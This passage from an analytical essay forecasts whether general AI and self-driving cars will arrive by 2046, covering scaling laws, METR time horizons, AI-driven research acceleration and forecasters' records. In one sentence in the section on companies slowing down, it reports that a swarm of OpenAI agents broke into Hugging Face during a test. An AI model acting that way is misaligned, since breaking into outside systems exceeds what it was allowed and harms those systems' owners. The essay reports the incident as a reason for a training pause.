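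The trend could easily change over twenty years, which is several times longer than the period METR had data for. Progress would slow if the remaining failures came from increasingly rare situations, and training on each one helped the network less with the others. It would speed up if language models supplied knowledge that driving recordings lack, or if cars got much more powerful computers. Volunteers may also start using a better system on harder roads, which would make its progress look slower than it was.

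Waymo's record is a reason not to treat Tesla's trend as a limit on current techniques. Waymo combines existing techniques differently, and its cars already have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the places where they operate, with about twenty years remaining.

### If general AI came first

A general AI that matched skilled people at nearly all intellectual work could, by definition, do most of the work of engineers who develop self-driving cars. It could search driving recordings for near misses, build better simulators, write the software and invent new ways of training it. It wouldn't need to be fast enough to drive the car itself, because it could train a smaller network to do that. If general AI came first, general self-driving might therefore follow within a few years.

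Some of the remaining work would still take time, no matter how clever the engineers were. Self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show that they were no deadlier than human drivers. Ten thousand cars, each driving 150 miles a day, would take about six months to do this. Better simulators might reduce the need for road tests, but engineers would have to check the simulators against real roads, including in conditions that come only once a year, such as a Denver winter.

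The cars might also need new hardware, such as a sensor that works through heavy spray or a faster computer that doesn't drain the battery. A general AI could design these parts, but factories would still have to make them. Laws and permits could delay the road tests.

If general AI arrived in 2035, there would probably be enough time for all of this before the end of 2046, but there probably wouldn't be if it arrived in 2045. Anyone who is confident that no car will be able to drive everywhere by the end of 2046 should therefore be nearly as confident that general AI won't arrive in the next decade.

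## Why some researchers expect faster progress, and what forecasters say

Some researchers do expect general AI within the next decade. They reject the sceptic's fifth premise, that more data and computing won't remove the present limits by 2046. Their argument has four steps:

1. AI systems have become steadily more capable as companies trained them with more computing and data.
2. The length of task that these systems can complete has doubled every few months.
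3. AI now does part of the work of AI research, which should speed up further progress.
4. General AI may therefore arrive well before 2046.

The last step is a projection, so someone could accept the first three and still expect progress to stall.

### Computing, data and capability

In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes to find out how errors fall with scale. They fitted this formula to the results:

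L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

L is a model's error at predicting the next piece of text, N is the number of adjustable settings in the network, and D is the amount of training text. E is the error that would remain however large N and D became. The other letters are fitted numbers, with α about 0.34 and β about 0.28. With these values, a network ten times as large, trained on ten times as much text, has roughly half the error above E. Halving that error takes about a hundred times as much computing, because a network ten times as large has to process ten times as much text.

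Epoch AI, a research group, combines the results of many benchmarks into a single capability index, because predicting text isn't the same as doing useful work. Epoch estimates that the best models have gained 14 points a year since late 2024, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). OpenAI's own version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, and neither figure suggests a slowdown.

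The forum post *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that benchmarks can rank models but can't measure how much better one is than another, because a small gain in score might reflect a large gain in ability, or the reverse. This is a good reason to distrust claims that progress is either accelerating or slowing down.

The growth in computing also can't last until 2046. Epoch has estimated that the computing used to train the largest models grows four- or fivefold a year. Even at fourfold, twenty years of growth would multiply it by about a trillion, which no company could pay for and no power grid could run. So the first step is a much better reason to expect general AI in the next several years than in the 2040s. If general AI hasn't arrived by the mid-2030s, further progress will probably have to come mostly from better methods.

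### METR's time horizons

The best-known evidence for the second step comes from METR, which introduced its measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR gives AI systems tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and pays skilled people to attempt most of the same tasks. David Rein, a METR researcher, gave examples in episode 47 of the podcast AXRP. One of the easiest tasks, picking the file most likely to contain a password, takes a person a few seconds. Writing a short program to process a small data file takes an experienced data scientist a few minutes. One of the hardest, repairing a neural network after someone has scrambled its internal codes for words, takes an engineer about eight hours.

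METR fits a curve to the results to find each model's 50% horizon, which measures how difficult the work is, not how long the AI can run by itself.

The first three horizons in the table come from METR's January 2026 estimates, made before it corrected a mistake in its analysis that March. The figures for the two Opus models come from METR's later data, as given in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The last 50% figure comes from Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), which relays a report in The Information.

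| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | – |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 70 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Early 2026 | At least 16 hours | About 4 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week | – |

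METR estimated in January that the horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since the start of 2024. Faisal puts the latest doubling time at 3.6 months, or about 110 days.

The recent numbers are very uncertain because METR has had few long tasks. To find a model's limit, it needs tasks that the model usually fails, and by early 2026 there weren't many left. METR's January set had 228 tasks, of which 31 would take a person eight hours or more. It had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. Lee (2026) concluded in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that nobody could tell whether the acceleration was real or a statistical artefact. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that any measurement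 above 16 hours was unreliable.

METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), was an attempt to deal with this. It includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

For a 2046 deadline, the uncertainty matters less than it seems. A working year is about 50 times as long as a working week, so the horizon needs 5.6 doublings to grow from a week to a year. It would reach a year in mid-2028 if each doubling takes 3.6 months, and around the start of 2030 at the older pace of seven months. If today's horizon is only a third of the estimate, it would reach a year less than 12 months later than that, even at the slower pace. The projection could still be badly wrong if the doublings stop.

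The recent speed of progress may be temporary. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* estimates that time horizons have been growing tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and attributes the difference to reinforcement learning. A company that uses 1% of its computing for reinforcement learning can increase that fiftyfold by shifting computing from other work, but one that already uses half can only double it. The post therefore predicts slower growth from 2026 or 2027, though it still puts general AI about three years away.

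### Whether half the time is good enough

After the May update, Marcus objected in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that 50% was a low bar and that the main problem with these systems had always been reliability. He also pointed out that the measure covers only software tasks, and he credited much of the improvement to symbolic tools, such as programs that run and check code, rather than to larger models. His point about tools is a fair reply only to people who think larger models alone are enough, since tools are current techniques too.

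The reliability objection is more important. A model can have a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length because it reliably completes some and reliably fails others. METR found that on tasks lasting roughly two hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. A manager could rely on it for the first group, but often nobody knows in advance which tasks those are. The 80% horizon is therefore a better guide to how much work people can hand over without checking it.

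METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring it would take many more short tasks and a few faulty tasks would distort the result. For Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon is about ten times the 80% horizon. Extending METR's curve to 99% gives a rough estimate of 20 seconds, or about 1/2,300 of the 50% horizon.

A factor of 2,300 is only about 11 doublings. If the 99% horizon grew as fast as the 50% one, requiring 99% reliability would delay each milestone by under four years at the recent pace and by six and a half years at the older one. METR expects the trends to be similar, since they have been for 50% and 80%. So requiring high reliability doesn't delay general AI past 2046 unless the 99% horizon grows more slowly than the 50% one.

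### Results from real work

There is some evidence that it does. OpenAI has published how often its agents complete tasks that its own researchers give them. Its latest figures, reported in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, compare the autumn with March 2026:

| Time the task would take a person | March | Autumn |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
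| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Fitting METR's type of curve to these numbers gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in the autumn. That growth is nearly as fast as METR's trend, although the autumn horizon is still about 18 times shorter than a working week. But the 80% horizon hardly grew, from about 13 minutes to 16. The agents seem to have become much more likely to finish long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones.

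This is a lot to conclude from four percentages, and OpenAI warns that its staff may have given the agents different kinds of tasks as the models improved. But Ramez Naam, a technology writer, reached a similar result from more detailed data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He estimates that AI systems complete 80% of real research tasks lasting about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure allows for ambiguous or impossible requests. Projections based on Epoch's index and METR's benchmark are 33 and 41 times higher.

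Naam concedes that exponential growth would soon close even a hundredfold gap, which is only seven doublings. His more serious claim is that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend implies. Four months is too short to settle the matter, but if the slower growth continues for another year or two, it will be a good reason to expect general AI later than METR's chart suggests.

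Part of the gap arises because METR times newcomers, who are slower than people who already know the job. Witkin also argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR used a small, biased sample of testers. The tasks are tidier than most jobs. A computer can score them, they involve no colleagues or rivals, and mistakes seldom have lasting consequences.

In its November update, METR tested models on some work that needs more judgement. In one test, models designed new evaluations for METR to use, and its staff didn't consider any of them useful, according to Newsroom America. In another, the models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. Companies can train models by trial and error on mathematics and code because a program can check the answers at once. Nobody can quickly check whether a new line of research was worth starting, so progress may be slower in that kind of work, which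 general AI would also have to do.

### AI that works on AI

For the third step, it matters which parts of AI research the systems can do. OpenAI's agents succeeded in 79% of requests to monitor a model's training and 72% of technical questions, but only 25% of attempts to write the software that runs finished models for users. The company's researchers said people had supplied most of the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, though one remembered an agent suggesting important ones. Still, in a survey of 101 research staff, the median respondent said they would rather lose 40% of their team for three months than lose access to the best coding agents.

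METR has also compared what people and AI agents achieve for the same money. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test based on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Human contributors had put in roughly $2,500 worth of work for each 1% improvement. Of the six AI models METR tried, only GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real progress, speeding up the training by about 1% and 1.5%. The agents did better than people for the same money only on budgets of $3,300 at most, presumably because the agents ran out of good ideas sooner. But METR started the agents from a highly optimised program, and newer models might do better.

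By Anthropic's own index, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did the work under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Even if the figure is right, it doesn't imply that research is much faster. If that 26% took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would be about 1.35 times as fast (1/(1 − 0.26)). However, AI can also speed up the work that people lead.

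Anthropic's September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 reported no sustained doubling of the pace of progress that the company could attribute to AI. In November, METR published its own investigation of Anthropic. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times) since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, and that AI probably accounted for most of the increase.

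The two findings are compatible. If progress doubled and AI caused 60% of the increase, AI alone made progress 1.6 times as fast, which is close to the "at least 1.5" that Mowshowitz takes from the system card. But the estimate has weaknesses. Naam points out that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, and cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which higher spending explains much of the acceleration. Anthropic also had METR remove some of the most important evidence from the public report, so outsiders can't check that evidence.

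### Whether the gains would feed on themselves

People who expect very fast progress think better AI could do more AI research and so produce still better AI. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a METR pilot study, notes that in some economic models, many years of progress happen within months once AI has automated the research.

Whether that happens depends on how fast new ideas become harder to find. Suppose AI does all the research, and each doubling in the quality of AI software doubles the research effort AI can supply. If each doubling in quality needs d times as much effort as the one before, it takes d/2 times as long.

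If d is 3 and the first doubling takes a year, the next takes 18 months and the one after that 27, so progress slows down even though AI does all the work. If d is 1.5, the times are 12 months, 9 months, 6.75 months and so on. Added up without end, they come to only:

12/(1 − 0.75) = 48 months

Real progress would hit some physical limit first, but a lot could happen within those four years. Nobody has measured d well enough to know which case applies. The calculation also assumes that progress depends only on research effort. If the researchers, human or artificial, spend most of their time waiting for experiments to run, doubling their number will help much less, and chip production will determine the pace. According to Mowshowitz, METR saw no bottleneck at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the report.

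General AI could arrive by 2046 without the feedback loop. At the pace METR measured between 2019 and 2025, the length of tasks AI can complete would double 34 times in twenty years. The loop matters mainly for whether general AI could come in the next few years.

Companies may also choose to go slower than they could. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August 2026, after a swarm of its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. In September it paused training and other tool-using work with its most capable models until it had better safeguards, and it later shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. These pauses have been short so far, since GPT-6.2 Astra was already setting records on ARC-AGI-3 in November. A longer pause, agreed between companies or imposed by governments, could delay general AI by years, so it might not arrive by 2046 even if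 current techniques could produce it.

### What the forecasters expect

Published forecasts of general AI differ by more than twenty years, partly because the forecasters are predicting different things. The AI Futures Project, a small research group, predicts when AI will automate programming. Metaculus collects predictions from the public on its website. AI Impacts surveys AI researchers. The Forecasting Research Institute questions both experts and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events. The dates in the table are medians, so half the forecasters or half the probability falls on each side of the date.

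| Forecaster | What has to happen | Median | Compared with the end of 2046 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project (April 2026) | AI could do all the programming at an AI company as fast as its human programmers could without AI | Mid-2028 and mid-2030 | 16–18 years earlier |
| Metaculus (July 2026) | One system passes a long Turing test, does well on academic and programming tests, and assembles a model car | October 2032 | 14 years earlier |
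| AI Impacts | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2042 | At least 4 years earlier |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters (spring 2026) | AI outperforms nine tenths of the professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047, if before 2100 | Up to 1 year later |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts (spring 2026) | The same | 2050, if before 2100 | About 4 years later |

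The AI Futures Project's two dates come from Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland. An AI could meet their definition and still be very bad at law or medicine, so they aren't forecasting general AI itself. But they expect general AI to follow fairly soon, because automated programming would speed up the rest of AI research.

Forecasts can depend heavily on how a question is worded. In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others when machines would be able to do every occupation. The combined answers were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. The two questions are nearly the same, because an occupation is a collection of tasks. The 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view, and that a median date such as 2042 is much less precise than it looks.

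However, definitions can't explain all of the disagreement. Metaculus's date is about 15 years earlier than the Forecasting Research Institute's, even though only Metaculus requires some skill with physical objects. The institute's standard is otherwise much harder, because it requires AI to outperform top professionals in every office job, while Metaculus requires it to pass a fixed set of tests. Some of the gap probably also comes from who answers, because people who are excited about AI are more likely to forecast it on a website such as Metaculus.

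The institute's definition is the closest to general AI in the sense of doing nearly all intellectual work, although it is stricter. The median expert gave an 80% chance that such a system would exist before 2100. If half of that probability falls before 2050, the chance by 2050 is about 40%, and the chance by the end of 2046 is slightly lower. Combining medians this way is only approximate, but it suggests that the typical expert thought the sceptic's prediction about 2046 was more likely right than wrong, at least under this strict definition, but did not think general AI was out of reach.

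The forecasts dated 2026 all came before GPT-6 Astra and METR's report on Anthropic. They also allow for future inventions, so they are not forecasts of what current techniques alone can do.

The same groups have made few forecasts about cars, and none that we know of is about a car that can drive anywhere. In an earlier round, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts expected driverless cars to provide about 20% of American ride-hailing trips in 2030. Services in a few dozen large cities could reach that share. In 2016, Katja Grace of AI Impacts and her colleagues asked 352 AI researchers about many milestones. The researchers gave a 50% chance that AI would drive a truck better than people by 2027, and do every task better than people by about 2061. The forecast for every task has since moved almost twenty years earlier, but driverless trucks will probably still run on only a few routes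 in 2027.

### How past predictions have turned out

Elon Musk's forecasts are the best-known failures on the optimistic side. In 2016 he said a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by 2017. The next year he said people would be able to sleep in their cars in about two years. In 2019, as Brooks recounts, he expected a million Teslas to be driving without human supervision in 2020. Tesla first carried passengers without staff aboard in January 2026, in one city. For eleven years Musk has been predicting full autonomy within a few years, so his current forecast of 2027 deserves little weight by itself.

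John Zimmer, president of the ride-hailing company Lyft, also predicted in 2016 that car ownership would "all but end" by 2025, according to Bangkok Post's *Self-Driving Cars Could Be Decades Away, No Matter What Musk Said* (2021). *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) reviews twenty forecasts about driverless cars that executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by Brooks's count none had come true.

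Sceptics have made mistakes too. Levandowski's 2022 remark about mines was already doubtful when Bloomberg published it. In 2021 Missy Cummings said in the Bangkok Post article that AI was bad at applying what it learned in one place to another, and suggested small, slow shuttles on well-mapped routes as a realistic goal. Nathaniel Fairfield, a Waymo engineer, replied in the same article that widespread robotaxis would not take 30 years. Five years later, Waymo was giving half a million rides a week. Fairfield was closer to right about taxis, though Cummings may still be right about cars that can drive anywhere.

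Rodney Brooks has the most useful record, because he published dated predictions in January 2018 and has scored them every year. He was right that electric cars wouldn't reach 30% of American car sales before 2027. He also predicted that 50 of the country's 100 biggest cities wouldn't have driverless taxis until at least 2028. That prediction isn't due yet, but he already counted it as correct in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, from July 2026, because he didn't see how Waymo could expand that fast. With Waymo in 15 markets in late 2026, he is very probably right.

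His worst miss was his prediction that, before 2032, no driverless taxi service would be able to pick people up and drop them off anywhere within part of a major city. In his scorecard he admits that Waymo's San Francisco service "looks and feels like this", eight years early. But because remote staff help the cars, he puts the prediction in a separate category, "hemming and hawing", instead of counting it as a mistake. Yet in July he agreed to count services with remote staff towards the 50 cities. Under that rule, he would have to mark the 2032 prediction wrong.

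Brooks was also too pessimistic about Tesla. In January 2026, he wrote that its taxis without steering wheels were years away from any realistic deployment. By late October, Texas had registered 463 of them.

Most of Brooks's predictions have the form "no earlier than" a given date, which makes them easier to get right. Someone who predicted that none of these advances would ever happen would also score very well until one of them happened. His long-range dates are hard to check for the same reason. He doesn't expect a robot that seems as intelligent as a dog before 2048, and by 2019 he was giving 2300 as his date for general AI.

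Forecasters have underestimated progress on AI benchmarks more often than they have overestimated it. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and its experts 8.6%, that an AI would achieve a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced such scores in July 2025. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40. By March she thought this was much too conservative, and Astra's horizon of about a working week is near the top of her January range. Some forecasts have been too optimistic. According to Naam, the original AI 2027 scenario had AI completing tasks of several months by now.

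People have generally expected AI products to arrive sooner than they did and high test scores to arrive later than they did. A new product has to work for strangers, cope with rare failures and earn money, while a model that passes a test has to do only what the test requires. General AI is between the two because it has to do real work, including the parts nobody can mark automatically, but most office work can tolerate an occasional mistake better than driving can. This record is some reason to add years to the forecasts based on METR's chart, but much less reason to add the sixteen or more needed to move the earliest ones past 2046.
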